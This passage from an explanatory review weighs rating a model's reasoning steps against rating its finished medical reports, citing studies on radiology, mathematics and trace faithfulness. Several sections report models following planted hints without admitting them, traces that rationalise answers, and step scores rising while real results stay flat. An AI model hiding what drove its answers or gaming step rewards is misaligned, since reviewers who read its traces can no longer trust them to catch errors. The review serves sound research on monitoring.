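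The wording of the instructions can matter too. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that changing a few words sometimes moved the F1 score of judges that check steps in mathematics by three or four points. A team should therefore test the exact judge and prompt it plans to use. The test should check whether the judge ranks good and bad traces in the same order as the experts do. Average scores are a poor guide, since GPT-4o's were within about half a point of the specialists' on most measures.

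### Rules that a program can check

Some professional judgments follow a written procedure so closely that a program can check the steps. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) uses such a procedure from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many medical trials. Reviewers must rate the risk that a trial's design distorted its result, and the researchers turned the published guidance for this into fixed questions. To rate the risk from how a trial assigned patients to treatments, a program goes through the questions in order and stops at the first answer that settles the rating.

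| Question | Answer that settles it | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper describe how the trial assigned patients? | No | Moderate |
| Was the method random? | No | High |
| Could anyone predict the next assignment? | Yes | Moderate |
| Is an imbalance between the groups at the start likely? | Yes | High |
| All four questions passed | | Low |

The model in training has to name each question, reason about it and choose an answer from a fixed list. Its reward is

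reward = credit for the right questions + credit for the right answers + credit for the right final rating

No judge model is involved in scoring, so a paragraph can't score higher just by being persuasive. This protection is useful because, as *VeriGate* (Agrawal, 2026) found, learned step scores can rise during training while an independent check of the results stays flat.

But the rules can't supply the right answer to each question, because someone has to read the trial to find out whether its method was random. Human reviewers had supplied only the final ratings, so Llama 3.1 405B wrote the answers to the individual questions, with the reviewers' rating in its prompt. Two master's students checked 20 of these traces and found 96.7% of the answers correct. The program checks whether a model's answers exactly match the ones Llama wrote. It doesn't score the explanation before each answer,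 so a model could answer "random" for a bad reason and still get full credit.

Pronesti and colleagues report that their training gives an F1 score, averaged over the low, moderate and high ratings, up to 20% higher than leading models and 6.5% higher than training with outcome rewards alone. The 6.5% is a difference in points on the main test set, where adding step checks to outcome rewards raised the score from 70.2 to 76.7. The best model without this training, gpt-oss-120b, scored 49.8 on that set. On the other two test sets, the step checks added only 0.5 and 2.1 points, so the benefit depends a good deal on the data.

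Other versions of the experiment show what the step checks contribute:

| Reward used in training | F1 on the main test set |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.6 |
| Step checks only | 35.3 |
| Final rating only | 70.2 |
| Final rating plus scores from a model judge | 56.1 |
| Final rating plus a check that the questions are in order | 71.8 |
| Final rating plus full step checks | 76.7 |

Step checks helped little without a reward for the final rating. Using scores from a model judge gave a result 14 points worse than using the final rating alone. This comes from one judge on one task, but it is a reason not to assume that any feedback on steps is better than none.

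Training also made the reasoning more consistent. In 89.5% of cases, the model's final rating followed from its own answers, compared with 50.7% for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. But the rating was also correct in only 75.0% of cases. In 14.5% of cases, the model applied the rules properly to wrong answers and reached a wrong rating.

Pronesti and colleagues tested no other kind of report, and note that the method needs explicit rules for the intermediate steps. Few reports are likely to meet that condition throughout, but many contain parts that do. In a suspicious activity report, a program could check that the narrative identifies the subject and that every transaction in it appears in the bank's records. This would catch the invented transactions that Naik and colleagues found. Deciding whether a pattern of payments is suspicious takes judgment and cannot be reduced to a fixed table.

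A program could compare each drug and dose in a clinical note with the prescriptions from the visit, but it could not decide whether the doctor had considered the right diagnoses. In a radiology report, it could check that the findings and the impression name the same side of the body. If the department had a fixed table for follow-up, it could also check that the recommended scan matched the nodule's size and the patient's risk.

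None of these radiology checks would catch the false step 3 in the invented case, because that requires information about what the earlier film shows. A program could detect the contradiction if an earlier report recorded the 8 mm nodule. But if the first radiologist also missed the nodule behind the rib, someone would have to look at the film again.

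## Whether rating the reasoning makes reports more reliable

Arguments for rating a model's reasoning often conflate three claims: that raters will find less wrong with the model's later traces, that its finished reports will contain fewer errors, and that the signatory will catch more of the errors that remain. Any of these can be true without the others. In the invented X-ray case, training might teach the model to compare the two films correctly but still recommend the same CT scan, which would improve its traces without improving its reports. The model might also miss fewer nodules but write traces so long that radiologists stop reading them.

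The claims need different tests. Someone has to check new traces step by step to find out whether traces have improved, and compare the finished reports with the films to find out whether reports have improved. Only an experiment with real reviewers and known errors can show whether errors have become easier to catch.

### Process and outcome feedback in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on problems written in ordinary language. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, then learned from those that reached the correct answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

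At test time each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a program picked one by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model. The researchers counted wrong final answers on 1,319 problems. For 200 problems that each model answered correctly, they also asked two people to look for wrong steps in each solution. These raters had passed a screening test in judging mathematical solutions but were not professional mathematicians.

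| Training | How the program picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
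| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers and training on reasoning steps led to nearly the same final-answer accuracy, although the first needed only a few tokens of human input per problem and the second needed hundreds. The models differed in their reasoning. For example, one problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The reasoning of a model trained on final answers included the false statement that there are two days in a day, but its total, 12, was correct.

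This experiment supports the claim that traces improve, but gives little support to the claim that results contain fewer errors. Even the evidence on traces is noisy. The 19.8% figure is an average across two raters. It falls to 7.9% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters marked it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. For the model trained on human solutions, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap between 7.9% and 18.0%.

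The ORM was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. The ORM's agreement with human labels probably explains why reinforcement learning with it produced traces about as good as those from the PRM.

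Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison six months later with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. They tested only how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that were newer than the model's training data, the process reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

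The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which could have caused part of that gap. The researchers therefore trained much smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Process labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. The researchers also tried a stricter outcome label that failed any solution in which the large PRM found a wrong step. This label worked noticeably better than one based on the final answer alone. Some of the advantage of process feedback therefore comes from no longer rewarding solutions like draft B, which reaches the right conclusion through a false step.

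These results support the claim about fewer errors, because the measure was the share of correct answers. Nobody rated the reasoning in the chosen solutions.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to scale. In their data, a small set of process labels did about as well as a large set of outcome labels, and process feedback outperformed outcome feedback as the number of labels grew. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on 9,856 step labels, while Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000. A hospital that paid for the 40,000 labels in the earlier cost example would be much closer in scale to Uesato and colleagues' study, which found a near tie.

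### Why a step in a report is harder to judge

A labeller can check a line of algebra against the lines above it, but to check step 3 of the invented trace, a radiologist has to open another film and may need to look behind a rib. The mathematics labellers also saw either a reference solution (Uesato and colleagues) or the correct final answer (Lightman and colleagues), and reviewers of reports usually have neither.

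A wrong step in mathematics also usually leads to a wrong answer, which exposes the mistake. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues caution against generalising from their results, and expect rewards for correct answers to improve reasoning more in mathematics than in other fields. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome is right also gets better at checking the steps. The argument for why this works assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome, which is often untrue of radiology reports, as draft B shows.

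In the earlier experiment, Cohen's kappa was 0.915 when raters marked the first wrong step in solutions to problems that the model mostly got wrong. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had already removed raters who often disagreed. Kappa fell to 0.34 when the final answer was correct and raters had to judge whether the whole trace was sound. Professionals who review a good model's reports will mostly be in the second situation, because most of the traces they read will end in a sensible conclusion.

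This difficulty also arises outside medicine. It is often unclear whether a single action by an AI agent was correct, so developers have to estimate that from what happens later (*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

The direction of this bias is unclear. In mathematics, outcome feedback already corrects much of the reasoning, so process feedback has less to add. Process feedback may add more in reporting, but the labels will be less reliable and each will cost more.

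### Whether the traces improve

FaithMed provides the most direct medical evidence on this claim. After training, Zhang and colleagues scored the models' traces on the same 15 criteria used for the step rewards. The table gives the results for their larger model, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Stage of reasoning | Before training | Trained with one score per trace | Trained with a score per step |
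|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clear question | 87.0 | 86.7 | 90.4 |
| Acquire evidence | 30.2 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Appraise it | 26.1 | 36.4 | 48.5 |
| Apply it to the patient | 23.3 | 34.0 | 41.4 |
| Assess the conclusion | 9.0 | 12.5 | 19.1 |

The average gain from step scores was 15.5 points across both models and all five stages, so the models clearly learned to do more of what the criteria describe. When the researchers left out the criteria for one stage, the smaller model's score for that stage dropped by 8 to 9 points for four of the five stages. The exception was asking a clear question, where the score dropped by only about 3 points and models already scored above 80 without training. Leaving out the criteria for this first stage also lowered the scores for appraising evidence and assessing the conclusion by more than 4 points each, so a poorly framed question seems to harm the reasoning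 that follows.

But the training had rewarded the same criteria used for these scores, so we would expect them to rise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. They compare the trained model with its untrained version and with the version that had one score per trace, but not with a model trained on final answers alone. That model's traces might also improve somewhat as its answers got better.

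Clinicians annotated a few example traces. In one, a child with leprosy has four skin patches, which is below the threshold for the severe form. The FaithMed model applies this threshold and selects the two-drug treatment, while the untrained model selects the adult three-drug treatment. However, the researchers chose good responses from the FaithMed model and poor ones from the untrained model. A blind rating of randomly chosen traces would be much stronger evidence. The physicians who rated DeepMedix-R1 did something close to this, and found it more complete than its base model but no more often correct.

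### Whether the answers and reports contain fewer errors

FaithMed also answered more exam questions correctly. The next table shows average accuracy on seven medical tests. Only some versions of the models had first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces.

| Reward in reinforcement learning | 1.7 billion parameters | The same after imitation | 4 billion parameters | The same after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
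| None | 38.6% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Final answer | 41.0% | 46.0% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Final answer and one score per trace | 41.5% | 43.8% | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| Final answer and a score per step | 47.8% | 47.1% | 61.2% | 59.5% |

Without imitation, step scores added 6.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one, compared with rewarding only the final answer. A single score for the whole trace added almost nothing, and after imitation it made the results slightly worse. This is good evidence that feedback on reasoning can improve answers if each score is applied to the step it rates.

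However, the benefit depends on the starting point. After imitation, step scores added only 1.1 and 2.1 points. For the larger model, more than half of the 4.7-point gain came from one test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On the other six tests the average gain was about 2.5 points, and on one of them accuracy fell. Calculations have definite steps, so this pattern is consistent with the mathematics experiments. The models were also small. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, averaged 77.6% on the same tests, and step scores may help less with a model that already reasons well.

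All of this concerns exam questions with one correct answer. Two studies of chest X-rays come closer to reporting, although neither used expert ratings.

Luo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning*, built a system called DiagCoT by training a general model with 7 billion parameters in three stages:

1. The model learns to write reports from about 220,000 pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports. Only the layer that connects the image to the language model changes.
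2. The model learns to reason before it reports. A larger model, which can see the radiologist's report, writes the example traces. If its conclusion is wrong, it gets up to three more attempts, in which it may take a new route, go back to an earlier point, check its work or criticise it. A second large model then discards traces that don't agree with the report.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the required layout and overlap in wording with the radiologist's report.

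Radiologists contributed their old reports and never saw the reasoning traces. To see what each stage adds, the researchers left stages out and measured BLEU-3, which counts runs of up to three words that the new report shares with the reference. The full system scored 13.4 out of 100. Leaving out the reasoning stage lowered the score by 2.7 points, and leaving out the initial report training lowered it by 1 point. With reinforcement learning alone, the system scored 4.9.

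The 2.7 points can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the reasoning stage was also the only stage of supervised training that changed the language model itself. The report training had adjusted only the connecting layer. A fair test would replace the reasoning examples with ordinary reports and train the same parts of the model for the same time. Word overlap is also a weak measure, because a report of fluid around the lungs shares most of its words with a report of no fluid, and the training had directly rewarded this overlap. On CIDEr, another measure of overlap, one of the shortened versions scored higher than the full system (0.155 against 0.115). The published figures for recognising diseases are also inconsistent, with an average AUC (a measure of how well a model separates sick from healthy cases) of 0.76 in the abstract and 0.628 in the results.

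In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with and without prior training in reasoning, a comparison missing from DiagCoT. They first trained a model, RadVLM, on more than a million image-and-text examples. Two versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, but one first learned to reason from about 28,000 example traces. For reports, the reward was RadCliQ, applied only to the finished report. RadCliQ combines several measures of wording and clinical content and matches experts' judgements better than any of them alone.

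| Measure | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| RadCliQ (lower is better) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Findings that match the reference (CheXbert F1) | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| Clinical errors and matches, judged by a model (GREEN) | 32.7 | 32.9 |
| Locating anatomy in the image | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| Locating abnormalities in the image | 45.9 | 43.9 |
| Locating findings from a written description, in two collections | 87.9 and 63.0 | 86.4 and 60.5 |

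The versions with and without reasoning wrote equally good reports, but the one without reasoning was slightly better at locating most things. It also needed less computation because it didn't write a reasoning trace. When the researchers applied the same reinforcement learning to a general model with no radiology training, the version without reasoning had a larger lead, scoring 36.0 against 27.6 for locating abnormalities. DeepMedix-R1's results don't show whether reasoning helps, because its developers combined it with reinforcement learning and did not test the two separately.

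Gundersen and colleagues caution that their example traces may teach a model to justify an answer it already has rather than to find one. The model that wrote the traces could see the correct report and was told to write as if it were reading the image directly. The researchers also tried traces from a model that could not see the correct report, keeping the best of eight attempts for each image. These led to lower rewards in preliminary runs, so their concern may not explain the result. They suggest that radiologists design the examples in future work.

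The experiment also used only single frontal X-rays, and mentions of earlier films had been removed from the reference reports. Describing one image in a couple of sentences may need little explicit reasoning. Comparing two films taken two years apart, as in the invented case, might need more, but this experiment could not have detected a benefit there. The study shows that writing out reasoning doesn't automatically improve reports. Since nobody rated the traces, it doesn't show what would happen if radiologists corrected that reasoning.

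The physicians who worked with Wang and colleagues preferred finished clinical notes chosen by better step-scoring models. They did not count errors in the notes, so this evidence about reliability is also indirect.

### Choosing traces by how they read

If a team wants to fine-tune a model on approved traces, it has to decide what earns approval. A clear, orderly trace is pleasant to review and seems likely to teach good habits. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested that assumption with questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. They fine-tuned four small models on four kinds of trace:

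- raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 that had ended in the correct answer
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, knowing the answer
- short traces that a program built from the relevant facts, so that every step was correct.

Separately, lay people recruited online rated the traces from 1 to 5, with 25 people for each kind of trace. Each person read five examples and judged how predictable, understandable and consistent with the facts the reasoning was.

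The raw traces got the lowest ratings, averaging about 3.4, and readers found them the most tiring. Summaries and explanations mostly scored between 4.2 and 4.6, and the program's traces between 4.6 and 4.9. Yet three of the four models answered most accurately after training on the raw traces. Training on the program's traces, which readers rated highest, gave worse results than training on the summaries and explanations.

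A team that kept only the traces its reviewers found easiest to follow could therefore end up with a less accurate model. One likely reason is that these traces are shorter and leave out the false starts, checks and corrections found in raw traces. Those steps are tedious to read but may show the model how to work towards an answer.

The experiment does not show that expert ratings are a bad guide. Its participants were lay people who compared different kinds of trace, which leaves open whether the better-rated traces of one kind would make better training material than the rest of that kind. They also mostly judged how easy the reasoning was to follow, whereas a radiologist who opens the earlier film and marks step 3 as wrong is judging whether that step is true. The study covers one narrow task, and one of the two largest models was an exception because it did not do best on raw traces.

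It seems sensible to keep readability out of the training score, or at least to record it separately from accuracy. A radiologist could then approve a long, untidy trace that compares the films correctly. If the person signing the report needs something shorter, the model can write a separate rationale for display. The team should also fine-tune one copy of the model on the traces that reviewers prefer and another on a random sample of the same size and kind, then compare their reports on new cases. If the preferred traces don't lead to better reports, selecting them isn't worth the experts' time.

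### Whether the remaining errors are easier to catch

The claim that rating the reasoning makes reports more reliable has the least evidence. The closest result comes from mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues let their system decline to answer when the process reward model (PRM) gave its best solution a low score. With the PRM choosing among drafts from a model trained on human solutions, 14.1% of all answers were wrong. Withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest scores reduced the error rate among the rest to 2.7%.

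At these rates, 141 of 1,000 answers would be wrong. The system would withhold 300 answers, including about 122 of the wrong ones. A department that could sort its reports this well would know which ones needed a second reader.

The system also caught errors better when the model's reasoning was sounder. Withholding 30% of answers cut the error rate by a factor of five for the model that had learned from human solutions, and by a factor of three for the one trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can judge its own confidence more reliably when the steps are usually correct, but they say this needs more investigation.

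A reward model caught the mistakes in this study, so the result is little evidence of how well a radiologist with a full worklist would catch them. The ratings that Bhambri and colleagues collected are only suggestive, because they didn't ask readers to find mistakes. Readers found the program's short, correct traces less demanding than the raw ones, which might leave them more attention for mistakes.

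### A comparison at equal expert time

None of these experiments compared rating traces with rating finished reports for the same number of expert hours, a comparison a hospital would want before paying its radiologists to rate traces. Uesato and colleagues did not equalise the human effort behind their two methods. Zhang and colleagues added step scores to outcome rewards, but a language model supplied the scores, so the extra feedback took no expert time.

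A direct comparison would use the same starting model, cases and training method for both kinds of rating. Suppose two groups of radiologists have 400 hours each. One group scores only the finished report, which takes four minutes per draft, including the time to open both films, so it scores 6,000 drafts. The other also scores every reasoning step, which takes six minutes per draft in total, so it scores 4,000. The developer then trains one copy of the model on each group's scores. A third copy, trained only on automatic measures, would show whether either kind of rating was worth the money.

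The radiologists who rate steps should still score the report, because Pronesti and colleagues found that step checks did little without a reward for the final result. Rating the steps may add little time. Lightman and colleagues note that when there is no answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake. But a trace can contain many statements that never reach the report, and checking them takes time, so the study would have to measure how much time the step ratings add.

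Both groups should also choose their cases in the same way. In a small-scale simulation, Lightman and colleagues found that labelling was about 2.6 times as efficient when most labels covered solutions that looked convincing but reached the wrong answer. Finding such solutions requires knowing the correct answer. A hospital could instead favour cases in which a later scan or biopsy contradicted a confident draft. If only one group chose its cases this way, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of that choice.

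Fresh radiologists, who don't know which model wrote what, would then check the results. The number of reports they need depends on how large a difference the hospital wants to detect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the approximate number per model is

reports = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of reports with a serious error. If rating reports leaves 10% with a serious error and rating traces leaves 7%, each model needs about 1,350 reports. At four minutes each, checking both sets would take 180 hours. If the true difference were only one point, from 10% to 9%, each model would need about 13,500 reports and the checking would take 1,800 hours, more than the two groups spent on the ratings. Having both models report on the same cases would reduce these numbers somewhat, since hard cases would then affect both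 equally.

Researchers could use the same models to test the other two claims. Radiologists would compare a sample of new traces with the films and rate them for false and missing steps. Another group would act as signatories. In the time they normally have, they would review reports containing deliberately added errors, some with the trace beside the report and some without it. Researchers would measure the share of errors this group corrects before signing and the number of correct statements it changes by mistake.

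## What a reviewer can and cannot learn from a trace

A radiologist who opens both films can find the mistake in step 3 of the invented X-ray case, but cannot tell from the text why the model made it or whether step 3 influenced the advice to have a CT scan.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A radiologist can judge whether a trace is plausible using only the trace, the case file and professional knowledge. They can measure the nodule, check the earlier film for it and decide whether the advice follows.

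Faithfulness concerns cause and effect, so it depends on what the model would have written if something had been different. Imagine two models that write the same four steps, word for word, so that a reviewer cannot tell them apart from the text. One compares the films and recommends a scan because it concludes that the nodule is new. The other recommends a scan for every smoker with a nodule, and mentions the earlier film only because the reports it was trained on usually did. If the earlier film had clearly shown the same nodule at the same size, the first model might have changed its advice, but the second would not have.

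A reader can catch some unfaithful traces but can't confirm that a trace is faithful. If the trace places a nodule in the right lung and the report places it in the left, something other than the trace must have influenced the report. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They ran no user study, arguing that people have too little insight into a model's computations to judge whether a trace describes them.

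Reviewers can rate a model's reasoning highly even when the model makes poor use of the image. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), three senior radiologists scored reasoning about 300 chest X-rays without knowing who or what had written it. MedGemma 1.5, Google's open medical model, averaged 4.13 out of 5. Its score for placing findings correctly, 4.34, was the best of the three AI models. In a separate test, the researchers blacked out the part of the film where a disease should appear, and MedGemma still reported the disease in 47.4% of cases. When they gave four models no image, every model reported findings every time.

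Another of their tests is directly relevant to step 3. MedGemma correctly described the change between a patient's successive films in 59% of cases when the films were in the right order, but in only 24% when the order was reversed. Its description of the change often didn't depend on which film came first.

These tests and the ratings used different images, and a blacked-out film may still contain other clues to the disease. Most of MedGemma's rates for single diseases are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from few cases. Even so, the ratings alone did not reveal the problem.

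### Planted hints

Because researchers can't directly observe what determined a model's answer, they introduce a possible cause and check whether the trace mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and count how many of those traces mention the hint.

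When Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. The rates were lower for potentially harmful prompts, at 20% and 29%, and fell as the questions became more complex.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used a blunter hint on 100 medical exam questions. They told the model outright that a wrong option was correct. GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two almost never did. The explanations had at most five steps, so they were closer to a written rationale than to a raw trace.

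An ordinary hospital file can contain hints too. If the doctor who requested the X-ray wrote "new nodule?" on the form, those words might lead the model to write that the earlier film shows no nodule. A radiologist could mark step 3 as wrong but could not tell that the form had caused the error.

### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace compresses a large calculation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. It may not mention the professor and still contain reasoning that helped produce the answer.

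They tested this mainly on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they replaced each trace that had failed the hint test with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so those traces had affected the answers. They also sampled 128 responses to each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, sampling more responses did little to raise that chance.

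A third experiment separated two routes by which a hint can act. Here P is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(question with hint, original trace) − P(plain question, original trace)

indirect effect = P(plain question, trace written after the hint) − P(plain question, original trace)

Suppose P is 10% with the plain question and original trace. If adding the hint to the question raises it to 35%, the direct effect is 25 points. If replacing only the trace raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. Zaman and Srivastava tested the professor's hint using traces that never mentioned the professor. They found an indirect effect in all three models on every set of questions, so the traces influenced the answers and were not just justifications added afterwards.

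The model used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of them. The conclusions held when the three-dots test was repeated on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

Their argument is a good reason not to call every such trace unfaithful, but it doesn't help a reviewer much. A radiologist reads one trace, not 16, and still can't see a hint that influences the answer through the trace without appearing in it. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes that researchers track such an influence by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning and seeing where the likely answer shifts.

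### Results on newer models

Later hint tests give very different rates. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers it influenced, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, but didn't mention it in the other quarter. The study used more explicit hints and a looser standard for acknowledgement, and the model may also have changed between the two tests.

How often models follow a hint without mentioning it also depends on the kind of hint. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), all eleven models sometimes did this with simple hints, at rates that varied about tenfold. With complex hints, it was rare in all but one model. The words "new nodule?" on a request form are a simple hint, so the finding on complex hints offers little reassurance in that case.

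Anthropic has reported that the test no longer works on some newer models because they no longer use the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. However, an AI system carried out the post's experiments, and the post describes them as no more rigorous than an interim research update.

### What happens when one measure improves

Hints are only one way to measure faithfulness. Sun and colleagues compared six others.

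| Measure | What the researchers do | Sign of a faithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the trace off before it reaches the answer | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Adding a mistake | Put an error in one step and let the model continue | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Filler | Replace the trace with meaningless symbols | The original answer becomes less likely |
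| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Input attribution | Estimate how much each word of the question contributed to the trace and to the answer | The two patterns match |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget the knowledge behind one step | The answer changes |

The researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to score better on one measure at a time, then checked their scores on the other measures. For each multiple-choice question, a model wrote several traces. The researchers either fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring trace or used DPO to favour that trace over the lowest-scoring one. They didn't train on input attribution because it takes too much computation.

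Training on one of the first four measures raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on unlearning raised the other scores in 47 of 55. Among the first four, improvement on one carried over to another in only 96 of 144 cases. Training models to respond to added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the added-mistakes measure rewards sensitivity to changes in the trace, while the paraphrasing measure rewards stability.

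Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the training target because its benefits spread more consistently. The counts alone support this only weakly, since 47 of 55 (85%) is close to 40 of 48 (83%). The gains were also small, averaging 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with fine-tuning, on scales no wider than −1 to 1.

A developer who reports that a model's traces have become more faithful needs to say which measure showed this, and to test the traces with other measures not used in training. Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend on what counts as acknowledging the hint. They also caution that no measure can be checked against a known right answer.

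### Whether reading the reasoning helps people find errors

A trace could help a reader catch mistakes even if it isn't faithful. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied how a trace's format affects this help in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* Their 50 participants came from university classes and didn't need any expertise. GPT-5 wrote solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers kept the 27 of 140 problems that it solved correctly in all six.

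Each participant received three problems of one kind and saw every format for each problem, in random order. They identified the most important steps for one problem and rated how much they trusted the reasoning for another. For the remaining problem, they looked for errors in a mix of sound traces and traces with one planted mistake. The researchers prepared 42 flawed traces.

| Format | Favourite overall | False alarms on sound traces | Planted error located | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) |
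|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Reasoning behind the most common of five answers | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

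The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. Participants found little more than half of the planted mistakes in it and often saw mistakes that weren't there, yet they rated it second-highest for reliance. Plain steps were two votes behind in popularity but did best on everything else.

Participants' opinions were sometimes right, however. They most often said that errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller questions, and they located 90.5% of the errors planted in that format. But they also raised the most false alarms with it. If they had been rating traces for training, each false alarm would have labeled a correct step as an error.

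Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the error task, each participant read one trace per format, so each format had at most 50 readings, split between sound and flawed traces. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 false alarms in 26 readings and 5 in 24. The gap between plain steps and the plan format in locating errors is much larger. But on the factual problems, only the last two formats in the table contained planted errors, so the formats were not all tested in the same way.

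Readers also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format.

The study doesn't show whether a trace helps more than the finished report alone. Direct answers contain little reasoning in which to find an error, so their 60% isn't a fair baseline. The study's traces were also easier to check than a trace describing X-rays would be. These results support testing several formats with the professionals who will use them, rather than asking which one they like.

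### When professionals see a wrong suggestion

Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

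| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted the suggestions best but still got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures don't predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

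A smaller study of brain scans found a clearer benefit of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 cases with and without AI, some of which included false AI findings. In the cases with false findings, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With 30 readings per group, the study could easily have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

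A reader can also judge an image correctly but follow bad advice about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, breast imaging residents saw wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. A test of whether signatories catch errors should therefore examine the recommendation as well as the findings.

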